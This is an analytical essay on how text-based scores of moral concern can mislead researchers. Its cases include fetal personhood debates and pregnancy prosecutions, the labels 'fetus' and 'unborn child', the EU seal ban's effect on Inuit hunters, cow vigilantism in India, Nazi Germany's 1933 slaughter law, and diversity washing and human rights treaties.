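Pope Pius XII told Italian midwives that an unborn baby is human "in the same degree and for the same reason as the mother" (quoted in Thomson, *A Defense of Abortion*, 1971). Some American campaigners, who call themselves abolitionists after the movement against slavery, want the law to apply this principle in full. According to the Kansas Press Association's *900+ women nationwide criminally charged for their conduct during pregnancies* (2026), they believe that embryos and fetuses should have the same legal protection as people, and that prosecutors should charge women who have abortions. Their best-known groups include Abolitionists Rising, which T. Russell Hunter founded in Oklahoma.

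The best-known secular argument for this side comes from the philosopher Don Marquis. In *Why Abortion is Immoral* (1989), he argues that killing an adult is wrong because it takes away the victim's future, with the experiences and projects that would have filled it. A fetus normally has a future of the same kind, so he concludes that killing it is wrong for the same reason and, except in rare cases, about as seriously wrong.

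Marquis's argument doesn't require the fetus to have a soul or to feel anything yet. Wilson points out in *Abortion, Persons, and Futures of Value* that it focuses on the harm of killing rather than on the moral status of the fetus. An embryo without a nervous system therefore passes Marquis's test even though it fails Singer's, which is whether a being can feel. Critics reply that an embryo has no mind to connect it with its future, so it can't lose that future in the way an adult can. Some also object that the argument would condemn contraception. Marquis reasonably answers that before conception no single being loses anything, but this doesn't address the first objection.

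### The standing of the woman

The advocacy group Pregnancy Justice holds that giving embryos and fetuses separate legal rights harms pregnant people. In Jezebel's *Abortion Bans Contributed to Most Documented Pregnancy-Related Criminal Charges*, the group's president, Lourdes Rivera, objects to the law treating fetuses as "independent victims of crime". When the law does this, a woman's drinking, drug use or missed appointments can become evidence against her. Rivera's colleague Dana Sussman argues that violence against pregnant people, including by the state, becomes more likely when their rights come second to those of the fetus.

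A related argument appeals to equality. American law doesn't make a father give his child a kidney, or even blood, so a law that requires a woman to carry a pregnancy puts a greater burden on her than on any other parent. A defender of fetal rights can answer that the law already limits what parents may do. A man who starves his child goes to prison, and nobody thinks that law lowers the standing of fathers.

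The disagreement is partly about whether control over one's own body is part of moral standing or only a privilege. One way to identify a privilege is to ask whether everyone could have it at once, and slaveholding fails that test. The test doesn't settle this disagreement, because the right to refuse the use of one's body and the right not to be killed each pass it. The two rights conflict when one being can't live outside another's body.

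### A right to life and the use of a body

Thomson doubts that an embryo is a person, but assumes for the sake of argument that it is and asks what follows. She imagines a famous violinist with a fatal kidney disease. A society of music lovers has kidnapped you, because you alone have the right blood type, and connected his circulation to your kidneys. He will recover if you stay connected for nine months, but he will die if you unplug yourself now. He is certainly a person, with a right to life. Thomson thinks that staying connected would be very kind, but that you have no duty to do it.

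If she is right, a right to life doesn't include a right to everything one needs to live. She adds a case in which only the touch of the actor Henry Fonda's cool hand would save her life. It would be nice of him to fly in from the West Coast, but she has no right to make him do so. Boonin (1997) describes the resulting view as likening a woman who carries a pregnancy to term to a Good Samaritan, who makes some sacrifice to give another person what they need but have no right to.

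Many people agree that you may unplug the violinist but deny that the same reasoning applies to most pregnancies. They say the kidnapping resembles rape, whereas a woman who chose to have sex bears some responsibility for the fetus's need. Thomson answers that opening a window doesn't give a burglar the right to stay. The comparison is weak, because a burglar chooses to come in and a fetus doesn't. A closer case is a driver who injures a pedestrian. The driver owes the pedestrian a great deal, but courts don't order drivers to give up a kidney, even when the pedestrian will die without one. Another objection is that many abortions kill the fetus directly, whereas unplugging the violinist lets his disease kill him.

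Marquis and Thomson disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Marquis assumes, without arguing for it, that the morality of abortion depends on whether a fetus is the kind of being whose life it is seriously wrong to end. Thomson denies this. Her violinist has a future like ours, and she still thinks you may unplug yourself from him. A reader could therefore accept Marquis's account of what a fetus loses and still agree with Thomson about what a woman may do.

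Anyone labeling old debates about abortion has to record a writer's view of the fetus's moral standing separately from the writer's view of what the woman may do. A writer who grants the fetus full standing may still support abortion rights, as Thomson does, and one who opposes abortion to raise the birth rate may care about neither the fetus nor the woman.

### Why "fetus" leans toward agency

Ash and colleagues scored 31 words for people and animals, including "fetus", by how close each was to words for acting and words for feeling. "Fetus" ranked higher for acting than for feeling, by a wider margin than any other word on the list, although the gap in raw scores was larger for "human" (0.15 against 0.07). Survey respondents instead rated a fetus's capacity to feel above its capacity to act, by 1.75 points on a scale from 1 to 10.

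The table shows each word's rank for agency minus its rank for experience. A positive number means the word ranks higher for acting than for feeling.

| | Survey | Text | Shift toward agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetus | −3 | +9 | 12 |
| Baby | −9 | +3 | 12 |
| Infant | −9 | +2 | 11 |
| Puppy | −2 | −13 | −11 |

A fetus ranks only 2 places higher for experience in the text than in people's rankings, but 14 places higher for agency. Most of the anomaly therefore comes from its inflated agency ranking.

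Medical and legal writing could produce this. The agency list includes "cause", "harm", "decide", "control", "moral", "intentional", "responsible" and "guilty". A health warning that alcohol can cause harm to a fetus contains two of these words, and a report that a court must decide whether a woman is responsible for intentional harm to a fetus contains four. The fetus does nothing in either sentence, and neither mentions hunger, joy or pain.

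The shift for "baby" is just as large, so legal and medical usage is probably not the whole explanation. Writing about babies also often mentions other people's decisions, since parents plan and choose to have them and nurses help deliver them. Puppies appear in fewer such sentences. Ash and colleagues warn that the positions of single words are noisy, so the fetus's first place is more useful as an example of how the measure can go wrong than as a finding about fetuses.

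The same mechanism could mislead a researcher about women. If a newspaper reports more prosecutions of pregnant women, "woman" will appear near "guilty", "responsible" and "harm" more often, and women's agency score may rise. Agency looked like the better of the two scores for tracking women's progress since the 1820s, but here it could rise because prosecutors were sending women to prison. Counting only verbs whose subject is the being in question would remove the agency that the fetus gets from nearby words. It wouldn't fix the problem for women, because the woman is the subject of "harmed".

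### "Unborn child" and "fetus"

The choice of label affects people's views as well as reflecting them. In-Mind's *Foetus or child?* describes experiments in which people took a supposed test of their knowledge about prenatal development, with questions that referred to either a "foetus" or a "child". Those who read "foetus" were more willing to allow abortion for reasons other than medical or legal ones. In follow-up studies, people who read "child" attributed more human traits to it, which partly explained their stricter views. The samples were small (108 people in the first study and 121 in the second), so the size of the effect is uncertain.

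The label also depends on whether the parents want the pregnancy. Media around the world almost unanimously wrote of the "royal baby" when they covered a British royal pregnancy in 2013. Owen Strachan, a theologian, complained that supposedly neutral media were adopting one side's language. Journalists were more likely just using the usual words for a welcome pregnancy. Either way, "baby" tends to appear in happy passages and "fetus" in clinical ones, so the two words would get different concern scores even if every author had the same view of abortion.

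"Unborn child" also causes a technical problem, because the usual models have one vector per word. A researcher could average the vectors for "unborn" and "child", but the vector for "child" is learned from millions of sentences about caring for children who have been born. Suppose the raw concern scores are 0.20 for "child", 0.10 for "unborn" and 0.02 for "fetus". If the vectors for "unborn" and "child" have equal length, their average scores at least 0.15, more than seven times the score for "fetus", and this gap need not reflect anything people wrote about pregnancy.

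Treating the phrase as one word avoids this, but then its score mostly reflects who uses it. For example, if 100 legislators each give a speech using the word "fetus", and 50 of them say that the fetus is owed something for its own sake, "fetus" scores 50%. If those 50 switch to "unborn child", "fetus" falls to zero and "unborn child" scores 100%, although nobody has changed their mind. Pooling the two labels restores the score to 50%, and would fix the same problem with "gay" and "homosexual" in the *Times*. The pool would also need to include "baby" and "child" wherever they refer to a pregnancy, but only someone reading the passage can tell when they do.

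Legal texts need a further correction. If a statute uses the term "unborn child", judges who apply it will repeat the term whatever they believe, so one drafter's choice can appear in hundreds of opinions. A researcher should count such quotations once or leave them out.

A text may also leave out the pregnant woman. When Poland's parliament adopted its abortion ban, the debate centered on the "conceived child" and ignored women's rights, according to Kuleta. Similarly, Thomson noticed in 1971 that philosophers mostly asked what a doctor may do and worked out what the woman may do almost as an afterthought, as if she were not a person herself. A concern score for "woman" wouldn't reflect this omission, because a debate that never mentions women adds nothing to the word's vector.

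### Where the law recognizes fetuses

In February 2024 the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos count as children under the state's law on the wrongful death of a minor. The couples who sued had lost embryos when a hospital patient wandered into a fertility clinic's storage area and dropped them. Several clinics then stopped offering in vitro fertilization for fear of lawsuits. Within three weeks of the ruling, the state enacted a law shielding clinics from liability, but it left the court's reading of "child" in place.

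The embryos weren't in anyone's body, so Thomson's argument doesn't apply to the case. The ruling also helped the women among the plaintiffs, whose loss the court took seriously, but it harmed other women who were waiting for treatment. A score with a single entry for "women" would average the effects on these two groups.

The 2025 case of Adriana Smith in Georgia is harder. Smith, a nurse, was about nine weeks pregnant when doctors declared her brain-dead in February. Her family said the hospital told them that the state's abortion law, which treats a fetus as a person, required it to keep her body functioning. Doctors delivered a very premature boy in June and withdrew life support a few days later. The state attorney general's office said the law did not require this, because withdrawing life support isn't an act meant to end a pregnancy. Ed Setzler, the state senator who sponsored the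 law, defended the hospital's effort to save the child. Smith's mother said the family should have had the choice.

Smith could no longer feel anything, so by Singer's test nobody could harm her. People who think the dead keep some claims will disagree. American law generally requires the donor's or family's consent before surgeons may take a kidney from a dead body, even when a patient will die without it. If the hospital read Georgia law correctly, a fetus there had a stronger legal claim on a dead woman's body than a patient waiting for a transplant.

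### Counting the prosecutions

The most extensive count of prosecutions comes from Pregnancy Justice and two law professors, Wendy Bach and Madalyn Wasilczuk. They found 902 women who faced 955 charges in 23 states in the three years after June 2022, when the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision ended the national right to abortion, the Kansas Press Association reports. South Carolina (381), Oklahoma (222) and Alabama (204) account for about nine in ten of the cases, and courts in all three have supported fetal personhood. The charges included 876 for child abuse, neglect or endangerment, mostly because of substance use. Only 13 allegations concerned getting, seeking or looking into an abortion, and 77 were that a woman had failed to get prenatal care.

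Pregnancy Justice's *Pregnancy as a Crime* (2025), an interim report on the first two years, draws its cases from requests for help, outreach, news searches and records requests. The team includes a case only if it has the charging document and can identify the defendant, the date and the place. The charge must also rest on allegations about a pregnancy, a pregnancy loss or a birth, or the state must have imposed a harsher or different penalty because the defendant was pregnant.

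This makes the count a minimum and a poor basis for measuring a trend. Cases averaged about 85 a year in the 16 years before *Dobbs*, according to Axios' *Pregnancy prosecutions are on the rise* (2026), compared with about 300 a year since. But Alabama Public Radio's *More women charged with pregnancy-related crimes since Roe's end* (2024) notes that the researchers can't rule out an earlier period with as many. South Carolina had 62 cases in the two-year count and 381 in the three-year one. The increase probably reflects both a rise in prosecutions in the third year and older records that the team found later.

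*Dobbs* did not create the legal basis for these cases either. *What's Dobbs Got to Do With It?* (Bach, 2026) states that prosecutors have brought them for decades and that, as a technical legal matter, the ruling did not cause them. Wasilczuk thinks, however, that it has made police and prosecutors more willing to treat miscarriages and stillbirths as crimes.

### What defenders say

Most prominent anti-abortion groups oppose punishing the woman. Eric Scheidler, president of the Pro-Life Action League, is quoted by the Kansas Press Association as saying that prosecuting women for abortion would require a police state, because officials would have to investigate every miscarriage as they would any other unexplained death. Hayden Laye, a lobbyist for Pro-Life Greenville in South Carolina, also opposes punishing women, and says that abolitionists fight his group's bills as hard as Planned Parenthood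 does. Hunter accepts that investigating miscarriages would be unpleasant, but blames the people who would break the law.

Hunter's position follows more directly from the claim that a fetus has exactly the legal standing of a born child. Scheidler's is more humane, but by taking it he concedes that treating fetuses and born children alike in criminal law would harm women more than he is willing to accept. He can still hold that a fetus has full moral standing, since laws often do not punish serious wrongs when enforcement would do too much damage.

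Nearly all of the cases involve drugs, and a person could also defend some of these prosecutions without believing in fetal personhood. In the two-year count, 292 of the 323 cases with a known pregnancy outcome ended in a live birth. Almost everyone would agree that a child who has been born has moral standing, and a child whose mother used methamphetamine during pregnancy may live with the effects.

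The details of the charges weaken this defense. According to Pregnancy Justice, 378 of the 441 charges in those two years required no proof that the woman had harmed the fetus or infant. In 264 of the 412 cases, information used against the woman came from a medical setting. If pregnant drug users learn that a doctor's visit can lead to an arrest, some will avoid doctors, which will leave both them and their fetuses worse off. We can't tell from a count of prosecutions whether this happens often enough to outweigh any deterrent effect.

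### Two scores and a disputed point

Here is how a researcher might report an invented set of legislative debates on abortion, after pooling the labels and reading the passages.

| | 1990s | 2020s |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that say something is owed to the fetus for its own sake | 30% | 50% |
| Passages that say something is owed to the pregnant woman for her own sake | 60% | 45% |
| Of the passages that favor the fetus, those that also recognize a claim of the woman's | 40% | 15% |

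Adding the first two rows gives 90 for the 1990s and 95 for the 2020s, which looks like modest progress. Someone who agrees with Marquis might welcome the change, and someone at Pregnancy Justice would call it a serious loss. The total hides why they disagree, so the researcher shouldn't report it. The third row separates speakers who weigh the two parties against each other from speakers who have stopped mentioning one of them, which neither score does.

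The table also needs a note on what the speakers disagree about. Some deny that an embryo has any moral standing, some grant it standing but deny that this includes a right to the woman's body, and others think its standing is enough to rule out abortion. The fetus's score could rise to the same percentage because more speakers reason as Thomson does, which may leave women's control over their bodies as secure as before, or because more speakers want to prosecute women, which makes that control less secure.

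## Animals and people whose livelihoods depend on them

Conflicts over animals should be easier to settle fairly than conflicts over pregnancy, because a seal hunter can, at least in principle, live from other work or a payment, while a pregnant woman can't transfer her pregnancy to someone else or be relieved of it by money. But conflicts over animals are also easier to miss in text. Hardly anyone who campaigns for seals denies that hunters have moral standing, but campaigners mostly write about the seals. If they leave out what hunters stand to lose, the score for "seal" rises while the score for "hunter" stays the same, and a researcher would report a gain and no loss.

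The choice of words to track can also hide the loss. Leach and colleagues represented humans in their study of speciesism by words such as "person", "toddler" and "gentleman". None of their human words refers to a trade or a minority, so hunters or butchers could lose a great deal without affecting the human score.

Writers sometimes do mention the people who would lose out, but as villains. People can use concern for animals as a pretext for attacking a group they already dislike. That calls for a very different response from a real conflict of interests, although both can raise the animal's score by the same amount.

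### Seals and Inuit hunters

In 1983, after an outcry over the killing of seal pups, European governments banned imports of the skins of two kinds of pup. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1007/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) banned trade in nearly all seal products. It begins by describing seals as "sentient beings that can experience pain, distress, fear and other forms of suffering", and states that the ban should not harm the basic interests of Inuit communities that hunt seals for subsistence. Inuit may therefore still sell sealskin in the EU if the hunt is traditional, supports the community's subsistence and is conducted with due regard for animal welfare. Each product needs a certificate from a recognized body.

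Anyone labeling this text for who gains would list both the seals and the Inuit, but what happened to hunters' sales did not match that label. In 2020, the European Commission published these figures from Greenland, which compare later years with 2005 to 2008, before the ban.

| Greenland | Change |
|---|---|
| Seals caught (2014–2017) | −35% |
| Skins sold to the main tannery (2015–2018) | −66% |
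| Skins sold abroad (2015–2018) | −54% |
| Skins sold within Greenland (2015–2018) | −38% |
| Skins kept for private use (2014–2017) | about the same |

Hunters kept using sealskin themselves but lost their buyers. Skins had been a major source of income for many families in remote areas, according to EBCD's *How can we support indigenous people's sustainable hunt in the Arctic* (2017). The EU probably didn't cause the whole decline. The Government of Greenland also blames trade bans in Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and the harvest in Canada's Northwest Territories had been falling since 2000. Still, the exemption gave Greenlanders a legal right to sell to the EU but failed to protect their sales.

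The latest full official assessment, the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023), covers 2019 to 2022. Sales to Greenland's tannery rose by almost 6% but remained far below their level before the ban. Canadian Inuit barely benefited from the exemption. In those four years, Nunavut and the Northwest Territories issued four certificates in total, for two skins, three skulls and two fur-trimmed coats. Their governments report that Inuit fear breaking the rules, have lost touch with buyers and find the certificates confusing. The Northwest Territories had already calculated that certifying a product would cost more than it was worth.

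In May 2024 the European Commission began a "fitness check", which adelphi's *Support for a fitness check of Regulation (EC) No 1007/2009* describes as the first formal evaluation of the seal rules. In *Absence of Greenlandic Input*, Burke and Kielsen (2025) found no public submissions from Greenland in the consultation. In October 2026 Seals, Stigma and Survival, a research project at the University of Southern Denmark, still described the final report as delayed.

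Animal welfare groups defend the ban in Humane World for Animals' *REFIT EU Regulation on Trade in Seal Products* (2025), a letter to the responsible commissioner. They point out that EU citizens who took part in the consultation supported the rules and showed little interest in buying seal products from anywhere. That is a fair argument for the ban, but it also explains why the exemption doesn't work, since permission to sell is of little use when customers have come to see all sealskin as cruel. *Designed to Fail* (2026), which draws on archives and on interviews with hunters and advocates, argues that the EU never really wanted the exemption to work. The sales figures are consistent with that view, but neglect would explain them equally well.

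How much seals gained is less clear. Greenland's hunters caught fewer, but the law was intended to spare their hunt, and they still caught more than 90,000 seals a year from 2019 to 2021. Within the EU, hunters in Denmark, Estonia, Finland and Sweden shot about 10,300 seals between 2019 and 2022, mostly to protect fisheries. The ban forbids selling the products of these hunts, so Swedish hunters have to destroy or dump whatever they can't use themselves.

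The hunters' own governments have paid much of the cost. Polar Journal reports that Greenland subsidizes the hunt and Nunavut compensates its seal hunters. Three Canadian senators wrote in EUobserver that their committee had heard of dramatic rises in poverty and suicide in Inuit communities after the import bans. Such testimony can't separate the effects of the bans from those of the communities' other problems, but it shouldn't be ignored.

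Some campaigners did mention the hunters. According to Cimellaro's *Revive and promote the seal hunt, federal report recommends*, Paul McCartney, who protested against the Canadian hunt in 2006, said he was concerned about "the economics for the people" but thought there were other ways to do it. When a World Trade Organization panel accepted the ban on moral grounds, the Swedish politician Carl Schlyter celebrated the result in Greens/EFA's *Seal fur trade ban* as a potential watershed for conservation, animal rights and species protection, a list that doesn't include hunters. Greenpeace, which had also campaigned against sealing, apologized to the Inuit in 2014, according to the National Observer.

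### Cow protection in India

Most of India forbids killing cows, which many Hindus hold sacred. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, won national power in May 2014. Several states it governed then passed harsher laws, and self-appointed cow protectors patrolled highways at night, sometimes alongside the police. In a 2019 report on these groups, Human Rights Watch counted at least 44 people killed and about 280 injured in attacks between May 2015 and December 2018. Of those killed, 36 were Muslims. The other main targets were Dalits, whom higher castes once called untouchable, and indigenous people.

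In March 2016, men from a local cow protection group in Jharkhand state beat two Muslim herders to death and hanged their bodies from a tree. The herders, a man of 35 and a boy of 12, were on their way to sell bulls at an animal fair. In April 2017, a mob in Rajasthan attacked a dairy farmer, Pehlu Khan, who died two days later. His attackers allegedly tore up the receipts showing that he had bought his cattle legally.

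Such killings continue. The Centre for Study of Society and Secularism, a research group in Mumbai, recorded 14 lynchings of Muslims in 2025, in which eight people died (Mujtaba, 2026, *Report finds 28 communal riots, 14 mob lynching incidents targeting Muslims*). The India Observer lists cow vigilantism among the frequent motives, along with accusations of illegal immigration and of "love jihad", a supposed plot by Muslim men to marry Hindu women. Madhyamam's *Of 50 extrajudicial killings of Muslims in 2025* describes another tracker, which attributes nine killings that year to cow vigilantes or accusations of cattle theft. Both counts are below the 2019 figures, which average about twelve deaths a year, but this isn't good evidence of a decline because the groups define their cases differently and depend heavily on press reports.

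After Pehlu Khan's death, a BJP lawmaker in Rajasthan said he had no regrets because cow smugglers were sinners. Gujarat's home minister said his state had made killing a cow equal to killing a human being. The chief minister of Haryana said Muslims could go on living in India but would have to give up beef. Such speeches would probably raise a concern score for "cow". They might also raise the score for "Muslim" if they placed that word near talk of caring for cows.

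Some officials acted on the same priorities. In July 2018 police in Rajasthan took three hours to bring a badly injured man, Akbar Khan, to a hospital 20 minutes away, and he was dead on arrival. The police had reportedly stopped to drink tea and to arrange transport for his cows.

Many Hindus care sincerely about cows, and most of them don't attack anyone. It is less clear that the cow protection campaign has helped cows much. Farmers who can't sell an old cow often turn it loose, and strays go hungry or wander into traffic. In Gujarat in 2016, cow protectors stripped and beat Dalit men who had been skinning a cow that was already dead.

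### Germany in 1933

On 21 April 1933, less than three months after Hitler became chancellor, his government passed a law that required slaughterers to stun warm-blooded animals before bleeding them. Most rabbis held that Jewish law forbids stunning an animal first, so the law ended kosher slaughter in Germany. Kosher slaughterers lost their work, and observant Jews had to find imported meat or go without.

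A broader animal protection law followed on 24 November. The old penal code had punished cruelty to animals only when it happened in public or caused offense. The new law forbade tormenting any animal needlessly, and according to the official explanation, animals deserved protection for their own sake. A labeler looking for claims that something is owed to a being for its own sake would find a very clear example here.

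The slaughter law didn't mention Jews, but the surrounding events make its purpose much clearer. The Nazi party had organized a boycott of Jewish shops on 1 April, and the government had begun to dismiss Jews from the civil service on 7 April. A later propaganda film, *The Eternal Jew* (1940), explicitly presented kosher slaughter as proof of Jewish cruelty.

Some of the concern for animals was sincere. Animal protection societies had campaigned against slaughter without stunning for decades before the Nazis came to power. Switzerland banned it in 1893, and Bavaria passed a ban in 1930. Some, but not all, of these campaigners were antisemites. The Nazis could take over a cause that people already cared about and use it to exclude Jews.

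Their concern for animals also depended on who owned them. In 1942 the authorities forbade Jews to keep pets. Victor Klemperer, a scholar in Dresden, recorded in his diary that he and his wife had to have their cat put down because the rules didn't allow them to give it away. A state that protected animals for their own sake would have had no reason to kill a healthy cat.

The conflict between preventing animals' pain and allowing a religious practice is real, and a government can treat it as such. German law still requires stunning animals before slaughter but allows exemptions for religious communities, and in 2002 the Constitutional Court ruled in favor of a Muslim butcher who wanted one. Animal advocates can reasonably object that the exemption leaves some animals to suffer, without wanting Muslims or Jews to leave the country.

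### Telling a conflict from a pretext

The table compares the evidence in texts and policies that could help a researcher tell the three cases apart.

| | Seal ban | Cow protection | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| How texts name the people who pay | As communities with interests | Often as sinners or outsiders | Not at all in the slaughter law, as cruel in propaganda |
| What they blame | Mostly a way of killing | Often a religious group | A people |
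| What terms they offer | An exemption, with little help in using it | Harsher penalties | None |

Whether a text names the human party is the easiest of these things to check, and the least reliable. Neither the slaughter law of April 1933 nor a harmless leaflet about seals mentions people. To judge a statute, a researcher also needs speeches, newspapers and other laws by the same people from the same months.

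Blame is more informative if the labeler separates blame for what people do from blame for the group they belong to. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals condemns the "cruel commercial seal slaughter". This condemnation is harsh on sealers, but it would no longer apply to a sealer who took up fishing. The Haryana minister's remark, by contrast, set a condition on Muslims' place in the country.

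An offer of compensation is strong evidence of a real conflict, since people who want to drive out a group rarely compensate its members. The lack of an offer proves little, because governments often close down a trade without paying anyone. Another test is whether people who follow the new rules are safe, as they should be in a real conflict, even if they are poorer. Pehlu Khan was killed by cow vigilantes even though he had receipts for his cattle.

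A researcher could also measure how selectively people condemn cruelty. For a group *G*, let

$$\text{selectivity}(G)=\frac{\text{share of condemning passages that concern } G}{\text{share of the suffering that } G \text{ causes}}$$

Suppose that kosher slaughter accounts for 2% of the cattle killed in a country and for 60% of the passages that condemn cruelty in slaughterhouses. If every death hurts equally, selectivity is 60/2, or 30. Campaigners may reply that dying without stunning hurts more. If it hurts three times as much, the 2% of cattle bear nearly 6% of the suffering, and selectivity falls to about 10, which is still suspicious. Real estimates of suffering would be much rougher, but campaigners would at least have to say how much worse they think the practice is.

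The right response depends on whether a law reflects a real conflict or an intent to exclude people. If the seal ban reflects a real conflict, the EU could improve the terms for hunters by paying for certificates, advertising the exemption or compensating them for lost sales. Better terms wouldn't have helped German Jews, because the aim was to exclude them. India has elements of both. A farmer who reveres cows might accept a fair scheme for buying up old cattle, but a politician who uses cows to win votes against Muslims would soon switch to another issue.

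### People who value nature above outsiders

A person can care more about animals than about some groups of people without wanting to hurt anyone. In three studies reported in *Tree-Huggers Versus Human-Lovers* (Rottman, Crimston and Syropoulos, 2021), more than a third of the 985 participants gave animals and ecosystems greater moral worth than they gave people from marginalized or stigmatized groups. The researchers called these participants "tree-huggers" and those with the opposite preference "human-lovers".

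On average, both groups gave out the same total amount of moral worth. This might suggest that people have a fixed supply of concern and merely spend it differently, but it is weak evidence for that. Let *N* be someone's concern for nature and *H* their concern for human outsiders. Across a sample,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(N-H,\;N+H)=\operatorname{Var}(N)-\operatorname{Var}(H)$$

If the two kinds of concern vary about equally between people, the right side is near zero, and we can't use a preference for nature to predict the sum of the two. That would be true even if caring about whales never took anything away from refugees. As with the invented Ruth and Dan, we can't distinguish the two groups by a total.

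The tree-huggers also attributed relatively more mental life to animals and relatively less to human outsiders. These are correlations, so they don't show that caring about animals makes people care less about outsiders. But they are a reason to score the people in a conflict as well as the animals. If "seal" moves toward words for feeling during a campaign while "hunter" moves away from them, the campaign may be leading readers to attribute less feeling to hunters as well as informing them about seals.

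### "Slaveholders had livelihoods too"

Animal advocates can answer appeals to hunters' incomes by comparing them to defenses of slavery. Planters said that abolition would ruin them, and Liverpool merchants said the same about ending the slave trade. An advocate can argue that hunters' income from sealskin no more justifies killing seals than the threat of ruin justified keeping people enslaved.

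Depending on a practice doesn't make it acceptable. If a seal has a strong claim not to be killed, a hunter's need for money doesn't cancel it. But the comparison with slavery can't show that seals have such a claim, which is what hunters and advocates disagree about. The EU regulation doesn't assert that they do. It allows that hunters might be able to kill seals without needless suffering, and justifies the ban partly because nobody could reliably check whether they do. Someone who accepts that reasoning objects to how seals die, whereas abolitionists objected to slavery however kindly the owner behaved.

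The people who would lose also differ. Many planters were rich, and none needed to own people to survive. Inuit in northern Canada face the country's highest prices for store-bought food, have few jobs to choose from and eat the seals they hunt. Singer, who did much to popularize the comparison between speciesism and racism, accepts in *Practical Ethics* that people who must kill animals or starve may put their own survival first. This exception doesn't automatically cover selling skins to Danish shops, but it covers more of that trade than it seems to if hunters spend the money on the fuel and ammunition they need to get food.

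The comparison weakens the advocate's case most on compensation. Parliament compensated slaveholders for giving up something they had no right to, while hunters whose claim is at least arguable depend on subsidies from Greenland and Nunavut. An advocate can accept this and still support the ban, because Europeans who think seals shouldn't be killed for coats could pay the people who used to supply the skins.

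None of this excuses the men who killed Pehlu Khan. A government may be able to justify a law that closes a cattle market, and it can try to replace the living a trader loses. But a mob that beats a trader to death treats him as having no moral standing, and no view about what people owe to cows requires treating him that way.

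## The gap between inclusive language and actual treatment

The EU's exemption allowed Inuit hunters to sell sealskin, but they found hardly any buyers. Someone scoring the text of the regulation would have correctly recorded concern for the hunters but learned nothing about their income. All text scores have this flaw, because they rise when people write differently even if nobody acts differently. A society could start to write with more concern about pigs or prisoners without changing how farms or prisons treat them.

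This matters because language and treatment may not reliably change together. Durrheim and colleagues review two results that suggest they don't. Between 1910 and 1990, changes in women's share of different occupations explained only about a quarter of the variation in how strongly books associated those occupations with women. English-language books also went on associating women with homemaking, although women's position in work and education had changed profoundly.

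### How words and treatment come apart

A company risks little by making a promise that nobody can enforce. *Diversity Washing* (Baker, Larcker and colleagues, 2024) reports that American courts have dismissed nearly all lawsuits accusing companies of failing to live up to their published diversity commitments, because judges regard such statements as corporate puffery.

Inclusive statements can also benefit those who make them. Baker and colleagues found that companies whose talk about diversity exceeded the actual diversity of their staff got higher scores from Refinitiv and Sustainalytics, two large firms that rate companies' social and environmental records. Both firms rely heavily on what companies publish about themselves. Governments may benefit similarly from ratifying human rights treaties. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, argue that ratifying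 can even make repression easier, because it makes a government look respectable and harder for others to pressure.

Lawmakers can rename a practice instead of ending it. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire, the law turned field slaves into "apprentices", who still had to work up to 45 hours a week for their former owners without pay. Apprenticeship lasted from 1834 to 1838. A researcher who tracked the word "slave" in colonial documents might date the end of forced labor four years too early.

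Concern for some members of a group can also raise the score for the whole group. For example, a score for "animals" can rise because people write more fondly about dogs, even while conditions for pigs get worse.

Sometimes writing expresses more concern for a group because its treatment has worsened. Ruth Harrison's *Animal Machines* (1964) exposed the cages and crates that British farmers had adopted since the war, and there was little reason to write such a book while most hens still lived outdoors. A count of passages saying that people owe something to farm animals would have risen just as the animals' lives were getting harder. Scores based on word vectors could instead understate concern, since protest also puts animals next to words like "neglect".

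### Governments that promise and repress

Human rights treaties are a good place to look for this gap because they record who made each promise and when. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) compared treaty commitments with conduct in 166 countries over nearly forty years, across five areas of human rights law. Countries that had ratified treaties generally behaved better than those that hadn't, but violations were common. Hathaway later wrote in the *Wilson Quarterly* that the average difference in torture between countries that had ratified the UN Convention Against Torture and those that hadn't was almost impossible to detect. Those that had ratified it included Algeria, China, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Turkey, all with well-documented records of horrific abuse.

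In Hathaway's data, 50% of countries with no recorded acts of genocide had ratified the Genocide Convention, compared with 47% of those with the most recorded acts. By Bayes' rule, learning that a country has ratified it multiplies the odds that the country belongs to the first group rather than the second by 50/47, or about 1.06. If the two groups were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the first rises from 50% to less than 52%, so ratification is very weak evidence of how a country behaves.

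Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer report in *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation* that repressive governments in general ratify human rights treaties about as readily as others do. They also don't usually reform before ratifying. According to *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations*, 81% of states violated the torture convention in the year they ratified it.

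Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui tracked ratification of human rights treaties and repression from 1976 to 1999. The average government ratified a steadily growing share of the available treaties. Monitors also reported a growing share of governments as repressive, though that share leveled off toward the end of the period. Guatemala ratified its first global human rights treaty in 1982 and had ratified all six of the main ones by 1992, but violations there reached an extreme level in 1994 and 1995. Iraq had ratified five of the six by 1994, when Amnesty International described its repression as systematic and population-wide.

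The fact that ratification and repression both rose doesn't show that ratifying causes repression. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argue that treaties do little through their own monitoring bodies, which can't enforce anything, but give activists a recognized standard to hold governments to. Their statistical analysis supported both parts of this "paradox of empty promises". If they are right, the language of a treaty can protect a government from criticism for a while and later help its critics.

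### Companies that talk about diversity

Baker and colleagues compared how much nearly every public company in the United States talked about diversity with how diverse its staff was. They counted terms related to diversity, equity and inclusion in about 1.4 million financial filings from 2008 to 2021, and used online profiles to estimate what share of each company's American employees were women or non-white. Companies' use of these terms grew about fivefold, while the average diversity of their staff rose only modestly. More diverse companies used the terms slightly more, but the makeup of a company's staff explained less than 1% of the variation in how much it used them.

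The researchers scored individual companies by ranking them each year from 1 to 100 for diversity words and again for actual diversity, then subtracting the second rank from the first. A company at the top for words and the bottom for diversity scores 99. They call any company with a score above zero a "diversity washer". This is a harsh name for half of the sample, and since the ranks are relative, a company can get this label just by writing a little more about diversity than its competitors.

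Diversity washers, companies that talk about diversity more than their staffing reflects, had about 38% higher odds of a discrimination penalty in a given year than other companies. The result is weaker than it looks, because having few women and minorities on staff raises a company's diversity-washing score as much as heavy talk does, and companies with few women and minorities may discriminate more regardless of what they say. A better test would compare companies with equally diverse staff that differ widely in how much they talk about diversity.

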